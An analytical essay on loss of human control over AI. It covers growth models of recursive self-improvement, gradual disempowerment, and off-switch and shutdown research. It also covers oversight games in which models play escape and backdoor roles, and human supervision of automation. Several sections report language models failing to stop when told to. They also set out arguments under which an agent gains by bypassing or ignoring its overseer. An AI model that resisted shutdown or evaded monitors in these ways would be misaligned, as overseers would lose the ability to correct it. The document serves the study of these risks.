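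Mitchell also suggested that machines might form a symbiosis with living things, as different organisms have done before, or move elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen asked what people could offer in exchange once machines did all physical and intellectual work better. He answered the suggestion about leaving by comparing the machines to an invasive species in Australia, which cannot collectively decide to move to another island. Any machines that stayed would have the Earth's resources to themselves. His reply about symbiosis is strong if machines would keep people only because they were useful. But machines designed to value people would not need anything in return, so he still has to show that selection would remove this value. His reply about leaving assumes that no authority among the machines could enforce a common decision.

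In the discussion of Petillo's summary, one reader argued that an aligned system would foresee this danger and shut itself down before it became harmful. Petillo thought this might work for a system still in the laboratory, which could persuade its operators not to deploy it. Once the system had been deployed around the world, a shutdown might leave the parts that are hardest to switch off still running and give them an advantage over the rest.

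Mitchell's broadest objection was that Ellen had shown a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. He thought that an intelligent system's ability to manage selection among its own parts would depend on the system and the world. Ellen replied that control and selection are fundamentally unequal, because a system controls a smaller portion of its effects as it gains components, while selection acts on any effect that helps a component persist. He added that even if the problem were unsolvable only in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

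The inequality alone doesn't prove that control is impossible, because a controller can handle a shrinking portion of all effects and still catch the few that would kill people. Participants in the discussion of Petillo's summary agreed that this premise is the crux, and Petillo left its proof outside the scope of his essay. A reader who asked for a link to the proof was told to be patient because the argument takes long conversations to understand. That may be true, but an impossibility claim needs a proof that other people can check.

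Ellen also distinguishes a weaker conclusion, that nobody can guarantee the chance of human extinction will stay below a reasonable limit, from a stronger one, that extinction is certain in the long term. If the risk stays at 1 per cent per century, the cumulative risk passes 50 per cent after about 69 centuries and continues towards certainty. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the cumulative risk never reaches 2 per cent. To prove the stronger conclusion, Landry and Ellen must therefore show that improvements in control cannot keep reducing the risk. The objections about restraint and redundancy mainly challenge this stronger conclusion, and do much less to show that anyone can guarantee the risk will stay below a reasonable limit.

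### Which premises could be tested

Researchers could test several of the premises without building self-sufficient machinery. To estimate s, they could let programs that copy and modify themselves compete in an isolated environment, and measure how often variants with unplanned side effects outgrow the others. To estimate c, they could plant faults like those used to test the shop's monitor. The premise about correction would gain support if some kinds of fault kept multiplying after repeated improvements to the controller, but would lose support for systems of that size if overseers reliably brought c above s/(1 + s), even for unfamiliar faults.

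Automated factories could provide evidence about whether machines and humans have incompatible needs. Engineers could measure which harmful emissions a factory can contain, how many resources containment takes, and whether that amount rises as the factory grows. If containment took few resources, selection against it would be weak. None of these tests could establish what every possible controller would do over hundreds of years, but they could show whether the proposed process occurs and how fast.

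The argument applies only to machinery that can reproduce without human labour. Until such machinery exists, people can still correct machines by withholding parts and letting the hardware wear out, although this will be harder if their livelihoods depend on the machines. Selection also still depends largely on what people build and buy. The last human jobs in mining, chipmaking and repair therefore matter more for control than their share of the workforce would suggest.

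## Models of runaway growth in AI capability and influence

Two feedback loops could put AI beyond human correction long before machines can maintain themselves. In the fast loop, AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. In the slow loop, AI takes over human work, people lose the influence their work gave them, and further replacement becomes harder to resist. Economists have equations and some measurements for the fast loop, but the case for the slow loop rests mostly on an argument about how institutions work.

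### A growth model for AI that improves AI

Let A be the level of AI technology, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = c·A^r

where c sets the overall pace and r describes how strongly today's level affects further progress. If r is 1, A always takes equally long to double. For any other r, the time from A to 2A is A^(1−r)·(2^(1−r) − 1)/(c·(1 − r)), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is 87 per cent as long at r = 1.2 and 115 per cent as long at r = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

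| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With r above 1, any fixed response time is eventually too slow. Suppose a regulator needs six months to notice and correct a harmful effect that grows as fast as A. The delay condition from control theory implies that a simple proportional correction works only while A takes at least 4.2 months to double. At r = 1.2, the ninth doubling takes less time than that, so the regulator falls behind after about 5.2 years. Cutting its response time to three months would delay this by only 15 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the six-month response becomes more adequate over time.

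Taken literally, the equation with r = 1.2 implies infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. No real technology can do that, so r must fall at some point. For an overseer, it matters whether r falls before corrections become too slow.

### What raises and lowers r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. They split r into two parts. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is well below 1 in most industries because ideas become harder to find. The other is feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the direct effect were 0.5 and feedback through AI added 0.4, r would be 0.9 and progress would slow unless companies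 kept adding researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the case where r exceeds 1 self-sustaining acceleration, because progress would speed up without added researchers or chips.

In this model, a machine able to design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. AI could do all the research and still leave r below 1 if each discovery made the next one hard enough. Conversely, r could exceed 1 while people still did part of the work.

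Bottlenecks lower r because speeding up one part of a process helps less and less while another part stays at the same speed. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work in a research project and people do the rest. Making the AI's part ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and making it infinitely fast makes the project only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, when its AI model Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint.

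Experiments could limit progress in the same way, since researchers with a thousand new ideas still need computing power to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The supply of training chips may also matter, because some improved algorithms only help in very large training runs, and a company that stopped adding chips would eventually gain nothing from discovering more of them. Other improvements are limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

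Progress might therefore come in spurts, with r above 1 until AI has exhausted the improvements it is good at finding. Revenue can raise r through another feedback loop, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. That loop is slower, since data centres take much longer to build than software takes to change.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. He calculates it by dividing g, the research gain that one improvement in AI passes on to later work, by σ, the rate at which further progress gets harder. If A is the exponential of his capability scale, g and σ are constant, and improvements take effect at once, his model reduces to the equation above with r = 1 + g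 − σ. The reproduction number is then above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

In Burtsev's model, extra money, staff or chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop, and a loop that has just passed the threshold can look like ordinary progress for some time. Counting improvements is also not enough to identify a runaway loop, because g includes only those that survive testing and reach the next system.

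Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so their growth would run away, even though an inspector who checked either company separately would find a stable loop.

Nobody has measured g or σ for AI research, and Burtsev presents his simulations as illustrations. He marks two arbitrary levels of capability and varies the strength of the feedback. Getting from one level to the other takes 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries.

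### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop is already self-sustaining. They measured capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, so they assumed that a 1 per cent increase in effort raises efficiency by 1 per cent. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

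Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly that period, the benefits of AI to Anthropic's staff went from uncertain to a reported fourfold gain in productivity. This works out at a 9 per cent gain in productivity per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain overall.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If it does, and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The average also does not show any recent rise in the effect of AI, which they believe is growing. In METR (2026), a research note from the non-profit organisation that employs them, two of the economists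 call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The fourfold figure is self-reported, and people judge their own speed badly. In a trial by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought they had become faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in an earlier risk report. It added that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which Anthropic had overlooked in its argument. Counting lines of code is no better, because a line may contribute nothing to the next model. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

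Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. These figures are self-reported too, and they measure Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of progress, so a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without developing better models any sooner.

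Estimates of how much AI was actually speeding up research rose during the year. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

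The best outside evidence came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed staff and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and did not think faster growth in computing power explained it. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

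This is consistent with the August report, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve fastest. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But if AI takes over more of the research, the pace could rise again.

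AI would raise the growth rate if r were above 1, but so would a single very useful tool whose next version helped no more than the last. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to check whether each of the next few generations of AI raises the pace again, after accounting for the chips and staff that the company kept adding. One estimate with such a wide interval can't support a precise date for fully recursive self-improvement, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so informed observers can underestimate this loop.

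### Influence that depends on human labour

The slow loop, described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025), needs no breakthrough in AI research. The paper argues that the economy, culture and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without people. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, buying and protesting. They also have a less visible form of control because they can withhold their work.

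Firms need workers, so they have to pay them, and ordinary people decide much of what firms produce by spending those wages. As wages become a smaller part of total income, firms have less reason to make what wage earners want. Workers can also refuse to do something harmful. If a shop's staff refuse to sell a dangerous heater, the shop can't sell many, but if AI agents do the selling, only the owner, the customers or the law can stop the sale.

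Culture has depended on people to create and pass on stories, songs and beliefs. This gave people many chances to drop ideas that made their lives worse. AI systems can now produce ideas, recommend them and discuss them with millions of people, so an idea could spread with much less human filtering because it holds attention or suits the firm that runs the system.

A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers have had to bargain with them, and some have fallen when the army or civil service stopped obeying. A government that taxes automated firms and uses AI for administration and policing would depend much less on popular consent. Similarly, in some countries that live on oil revenue, governments collect little tax from citizens and answer less to them.

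Kulveit and colleagues add that these systems normally correct one another. Voters can make a state restrain firms, and a free press can expose both. If all three need people less at the same time, each loses a source of correction. Wealthy automated firms could then lobby for rules that favour more automation and pay for media that support those rules. This could become a runaway process even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

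Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* is mainly about AI systems that seize power, but its three senses of disempowerment also help show what people could lose as AI's influence grows. People suffer domination when AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they lose the ability to build a good life, and disenfranchisement when humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. Gradual disempowerment could disenfranchise humanity while people still lived comfortably. Bales also points out that one party can have power over another without disempowering it, as a good basketball coach has power over a willing team. The spread of powerful AI therefore doesn't by itself prove that people have lost power.

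There is little evidence so far for the slow loop. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company had been filling a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior staff as its use of AI agents grew. But this is an unusual firm reporting on itself, and hiring is only distantly related to political influence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which would mean about 0.6 per cent fewer workers.

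### Whether people would still steer

One objection is that people keep their legal powers when they lose their jobs. Shareholders can dismiss a board, and a voter's ballot counts the same whether or not she works. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote.

Defenders of the theory can reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to become pensioners themselves. Ownership also gives limited protection, because competition restricts what owners can choose. An owner who keeps slower human managers out of principle may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Even if owners do keep control, most people may own too little to share in it.

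Norway has large oil revenues and remains democratic, which shows that a state can stay responsive to its citizens without relying on their wages for all its income. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work. Its example suggests that legal protections can hold if they are strong before the state's dependence on labour fades, but can't show whether they would hold once the state needed almost nobody's work.

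Another objection is that AI could strengthen people's influence. An honest AI adviser could read every bill before parliament, explain how it would affect a particular family and help thousands of strangers to organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems aligned with their users would not be enough, because many users would be competing firms and governments. If each firm's adviser correctly recommends replacing staff, the firms may all do so and together produce a society that none of them wanted.

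This reply is convincing about advisers acting separately, but advisers could achieve more together than it assumes. People already solve such problems with treaties, unions and laws, and AI could make agreements easier to negotiate and check. Whether it does depends on who has access to the best systems and what they use them for. The slow loop is therefore a plausible tendency that political choices could reverse, and the theory provides little basis for judging its strength.

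### Noticing each loop in time

The best early sign of the fast loop would be that each new model speeds up research on its successor more than the last one did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't show this, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves outside overseers relying on METR's judgement.

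Even without a runaway loop, METR's estimate implies much less time for correction. If capability grows 1.9 times as fast, a review that used to take 0.8 doubling times takes 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1.44 for a simple correction.

People at the company read only a small part of what its AI agents do. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, the agents worked six hours for every hour of employees' time. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Mint's report of the company's figures, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

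Human attention is thus both a bottleneck that limits r and part of the control loop. A company that removes it to speed up research also removes a check on that research. Lengthening each development cycle with more tests slows the research and adds a check. In Burtsev's model, an amplifying loop can multiply an improvement by at most the loop's reproduction number in each cycle, however many researchers and chips the company adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double. If a rule kept each new model out of AI research until it had passed another six months of tests, doubling would take at least 20 months.

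The slow loop leaves more time to respond, and its signs are public, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of tax that comes from wages. But the slow loop makes corrections weaker, and this can be harder to see than the faster growth of deviations that the fast loop causes.

Suppose a social harm would grow by 3 per cent a year if left alone, but voters and courts reduce it by 10 per cent a year, so it shrinks. If the strength of their correction falls by 5 per cent a year as they lose influence, the harm starts growing again after about 23 years, from about half its original size. It doesn't return to its original size until about year 62. These figures are invented, but they show why a falling level of harm is poor evidence of lasting control. A more useful measure is how often people still get their way when they oppose a profitable use of AI. Cunningham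 and colleagues cite a recent case in which local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

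## Experiments on correcting and judging more capable AI systems

Correction can fail because the AI system resists it, or because the overseer never notices that the system needs it. These problems are connected, since a system that tries to serve people has good reason to accept correction from an overseer who is usually right, but much less if the overseer is often wrong. Researchers have studied resistance with mathematical models, training experiments and shutdown tests, and oversight with games in which a weaker AI system judges a stronger one.

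### The off-switch game

A system can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would do better to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

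Suppose the shop's ordering agent is considering a large purchase of heaters. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the purchase is worth +10 to the manager and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Buying at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the manager always judges correctly, she will allow a good purchase and stop a bad one, so deferring to her is worth 6 on average.

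If the manager is wrong with probability e, blocking good purchases costs 6e on average and allowing bad ones costs 4e, so deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This is better than buying at once only if e is below 0.4, which is also the agent's chance of being wrong if it buys. When gains and losses are equal in size, the agent should therefore defer only to a manager who makes fewer mistakes than the agent would make alone.

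| Agent's confidence that the act is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 5% of the time | Deferring pays if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 0.1% |

The main objection to relying on this incentive is that it disappears as the system becomes confident. A system that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the judge ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and in some cases people would want the system not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

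Overconfidence is more worrying. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of a purchase when the evidence supports only 60 per cent, it will bypass a manager who is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Acting alone is then worth 2 on average, while deferring would have been worth 5.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the gain from deferring when the robot's estimate of an act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

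gain = σ² × (how strongly the person's approval tracks the act's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

More uncertainty raises the first term, but designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

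High stakes can restore the agent's incentive to defer. If a bad purchase would lose 100 points instead of 10, an agent that is 99 per cent confident gains by deferring to any manager who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers' model of an imperfect judge also assumes that mistakes become rarer as stakes rise. In that model, a judge who errs 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake would err about 0.25 per cent of the time when 30 are. Real managers may be more careful with large decisions, but they also get less practice at making them.

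Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to stop is itself evidence of danger. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that a purchase is good, but its manager, who errs 5 per cent of the time, tells it to stop. The chance that the purchase is bad rises from 1 to 16 per cent. If a good purchase gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, buying is still worth 6.8 on average, so the agent has reason to ignore the manager. If a bad purchase loses 100, buying is worth −7.7 on average and the agent should stop.

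This works only if the agent cares about the manager's loss. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance must explain why a system would care so little about people's wishes. That is a fair demand, but a developer who relies on a system caring about people needs evidence that it does.

The model also leaves out ways for the robot to learn about the act without asking the person. If the robot had another source of information, it might do best to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out another assumption of the model, that the person knows what the act is worth and only the robot is unsure. The manager probably knows best how much she would mind a warehouse full of unsold heaters, but the agent may know better how many customers will want one. As systems become more capable, people will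 probably keep their advantage longer on questions about their own wishes than on questions of fact.

### Systems that accept shutdown

Some proposals build on the idea that a system should learn what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a system that receives a person's shutdown command together with that person's preferences about its work. The paper also requires preferences about tasks to be independent of preferences about shutdown, so that an attractive task gives the system no reason to ignore the command.

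Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a method that would work even if the system had the wrong goals. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST), where a trajectory is roughly an agent's whole life up to shutdown. The agent would choose at random between a longer and a shorter trajectory, however much better one of them was.

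For example, suppose there is an even chance that the manager will shut the ordering agent down tonight. If she does, it will have earned 10 points, and if she doesn't, it will end up with 20. The agent can give up 1 point to reduce the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent. An agent that maximises its average score will do so, because this raises the average from 15 to 18. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities and compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Giving up the point would leave it with 9 points instead of 10 if it is shut down and 19 instead of 20 if it isn't, so it keeps the point.

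Thornley proves that POST leads to this behaviour if the agent also meets some other conditions. An agent that only wanted to make paperclips would behave the same way. He therefore presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents do what people want or to make them averse to resisting shutdown.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* tests a way to train such agents. The reward falls each time an agent repeats a trajectory length, and the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose lengths at random. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. They then tested each model on 500 questions of an unfamiliar kind, where it could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, much as in the example above.

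Training lowered the average probability that Qwen chose to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and lowered Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was each model's most likely answer to more than half the questions before training, and to fewer than 1 per cent of them afterwards. This is encouraging because the models had not been trained on such questions, but both probabilities are still far from the zero that the theory requires. The models were also answering questions about imaginary scores, which is very different from running a business.

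Thorstad objects that these agents gain safety by giving up performance. In a small grid game, an agent can press a button to extend its life from two steps to five and collect more coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, no matter how many coins it loses by not pressing it. The training experiment's measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each life only with the best one of the same length. A neutral ordering agent might likewise let the contract for its own server lapse, so someone else would have to renew it. Losing some performance seems reasonable for an agent that could do serious harm, but probably not for one that only orders heaters.

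POST alone also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that lack its neutrality. In the discussion of the training experiment, a defender of the proposal replied that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing, so people monitoring it would have a good chance of noticing.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference the system's highest goal, so that the system defers however confident it is. The lower goals are, in order, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. For example, if a task can gain or lose at most 10 points, while waiting for approval gains 100 and acting without it loses 100, no task can justify acting without approval.

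Nayebi proves that this design works for a single decision, and also proves an upper limit on the chance of failure over many decisions when the system has learned its goals imperfectly. The second guarantee is much weaker. Its conditions together require the system to value a reward one step later at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The upper limit then grows more than ninefold with each added step, so it soon becomes useless for an agent that works for hours. Nayebi also shows that if an attacker can rewrite the system, whether it will ever resist correction becomes undecidable, like the harm problem.

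In shutdown tests, language models have usually stopped when they could confirm that a request was genuine, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models did so every time. Researchers disagree about how far unclear instructions explain models' failure to stop. Thorstad cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the resistance seen in an earlier experiment by making the instructions clearer. In *ShutdownMod*, however, some models kept working even after confirming a request, which suggests that doubt about who sent it does not fully explain their behavior.

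Nayebi shows that a system can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To prove that his own design benefits people, he has to assume that the overseer stops every action that looks worse than shutdown on the available evidence. That assumption is harder to meet when the system understands its actions much better than the overseer does.

### Games between weaker overseers and stronger systems

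Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep judging AI systems reliably as they become more capable than their judges, for example by using another AI system to help the overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one player, the Guard, tries to catch or stop its opponent, Houdini.

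They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

Players with equal scores each win half the time. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate scores for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model had mastered the game. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. A 400-point difference in general ability can therefore mean a large difference in skill at one game and almost none at another.

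| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret enemy among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
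| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, opponents don't | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. In the off-switch game, if a system is only 60 per cent sure of its plan, deferring to a judge with a 51.7 per cent success rate would be worth about 1.2 points, while acting at once would be worth 2. The system would therefore do better to ignore that judge.

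These low rates are extrapolated from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to their results. The models they tested were only 274 points apart in general ability, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points ahead. The true rates could be higher or lower, particularly if one side's skill levels off.

How the rates change with ability may be more informative than their exact values. The results for debate are promising because, on three of the four sets of questions, better debaters did not mislead judges more often, while better judges chose correctly more often. On the fourth, better judges did hardly any better. Backdoor Code looks worse because Houdini's skill rose faster than the Guard's, but the more capable models mainly produced more faults that worked, and those faults were no harder to detect.

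### Overseers in a chain

An overseer might do better by working up to the strongest system through intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

In Engels and colleagues' model, this helps when the game favours the overseer. Suppose a Guard has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side. If the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, overseeing it directly succeeds half the time. Two steps raise the success rate to 83 per cent, and five to 88 per cent. With ten steps it falls to about 85 per cent, because there are more chances to fail.

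When neither side has an advantage at equal ability, using a chain of overseers lowers the success rate. Direct oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time, but oversight in two steps of 200 points succeeds only 6 per cent. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game, so adding more overseers would not improve them.

The calculation treats success at each step as independent. In practice, one missed fault could affect every later step, because a model that deceived its overseer would then be judging the next system. A Guard that finds the hidden fault in a program has also shown only that it can detect such faults. Winning the game doesn't make the model that wrote the program trustworthy, and somebody still has to turn that model into a reliable overseer.

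Even a high success rate may not keep people in control for long if every failure is permanent. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to half. If oversight must succeed once a month and fails one time in twenty, the half-life is about 13.5 months. Repeating the process every two months instead would double the half-life. If people can recover from a failure, the half-life measures how long they are likely to go without one, and control can last much longer.

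### What the experiments can establish

Experimenters can measure an overseer's mistakes in these games because they know the right answers, such as which player is in the Mafia or which answer in a debate is correct. The shop's manager has no such answers for the agent's purchases, and may never learn that she blocked a good one. Games can show that a method fails under favourable conditions, or that one method works better than another, but she can't use them to work out what her own error rate would be.

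Experimenters also assigned the models their roles, and a model that follows an instruction to deceive a judge may deceive less skilfully than one that learned to in training. In Debate, the two debaters argued against each other as instructed, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. They would like to test models trained to act as opponents, but they could not retrain many of the models in their study.

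The models were also much weaker than the systems people worry about. Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which newer systems have far surpassed. Their Guards were language models too, so the results don't show how well people would do as Guards.

Another approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a stronger model on a weaker one's answers. The stronger model is sometimes more accurate than the answers it learned from. This could reduce the harm from an overseer's mistakes, but Engels and colleagues didn't test methods that involve training. Without an answer key, it would also be hard to tell whether the stronger model had corrected the weaker model's mistakes or made new ones.

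Developers can still use the results to choose what they ask an overseer to judge. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater capability helps the overseer a lot but its opponent only a little. The shop could require its agent to attach a supplier's written quote and last winter's sales figures to every large order. The manager could check both in a few minutes, and if she confirmed the quote with the supplier herself, a cleverer agent would find it hardly any easier to pass off a false one.

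## Studies of people who supervise automated systems

The overseers in those games were language models, but most laws and company policies rely on human overseers. Psychologists studied people who supervise machines, mainly in industrial plants and vehicles, long before AI agents existed. More recent evidence about AI comes from hospitals and software companies.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but automation removes the practice they need for both.

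An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. They differ in the strength and timing of their corrections, which also determine stability in control theory. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has only watched for years may make the process oscillate. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

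Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an alarm at once must act on much less information. She worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

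Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

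Her remedies depend on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. In other cases, operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

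Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and other people's experiments and didn't measure how large these effects were. Later researchers have measured some of them.

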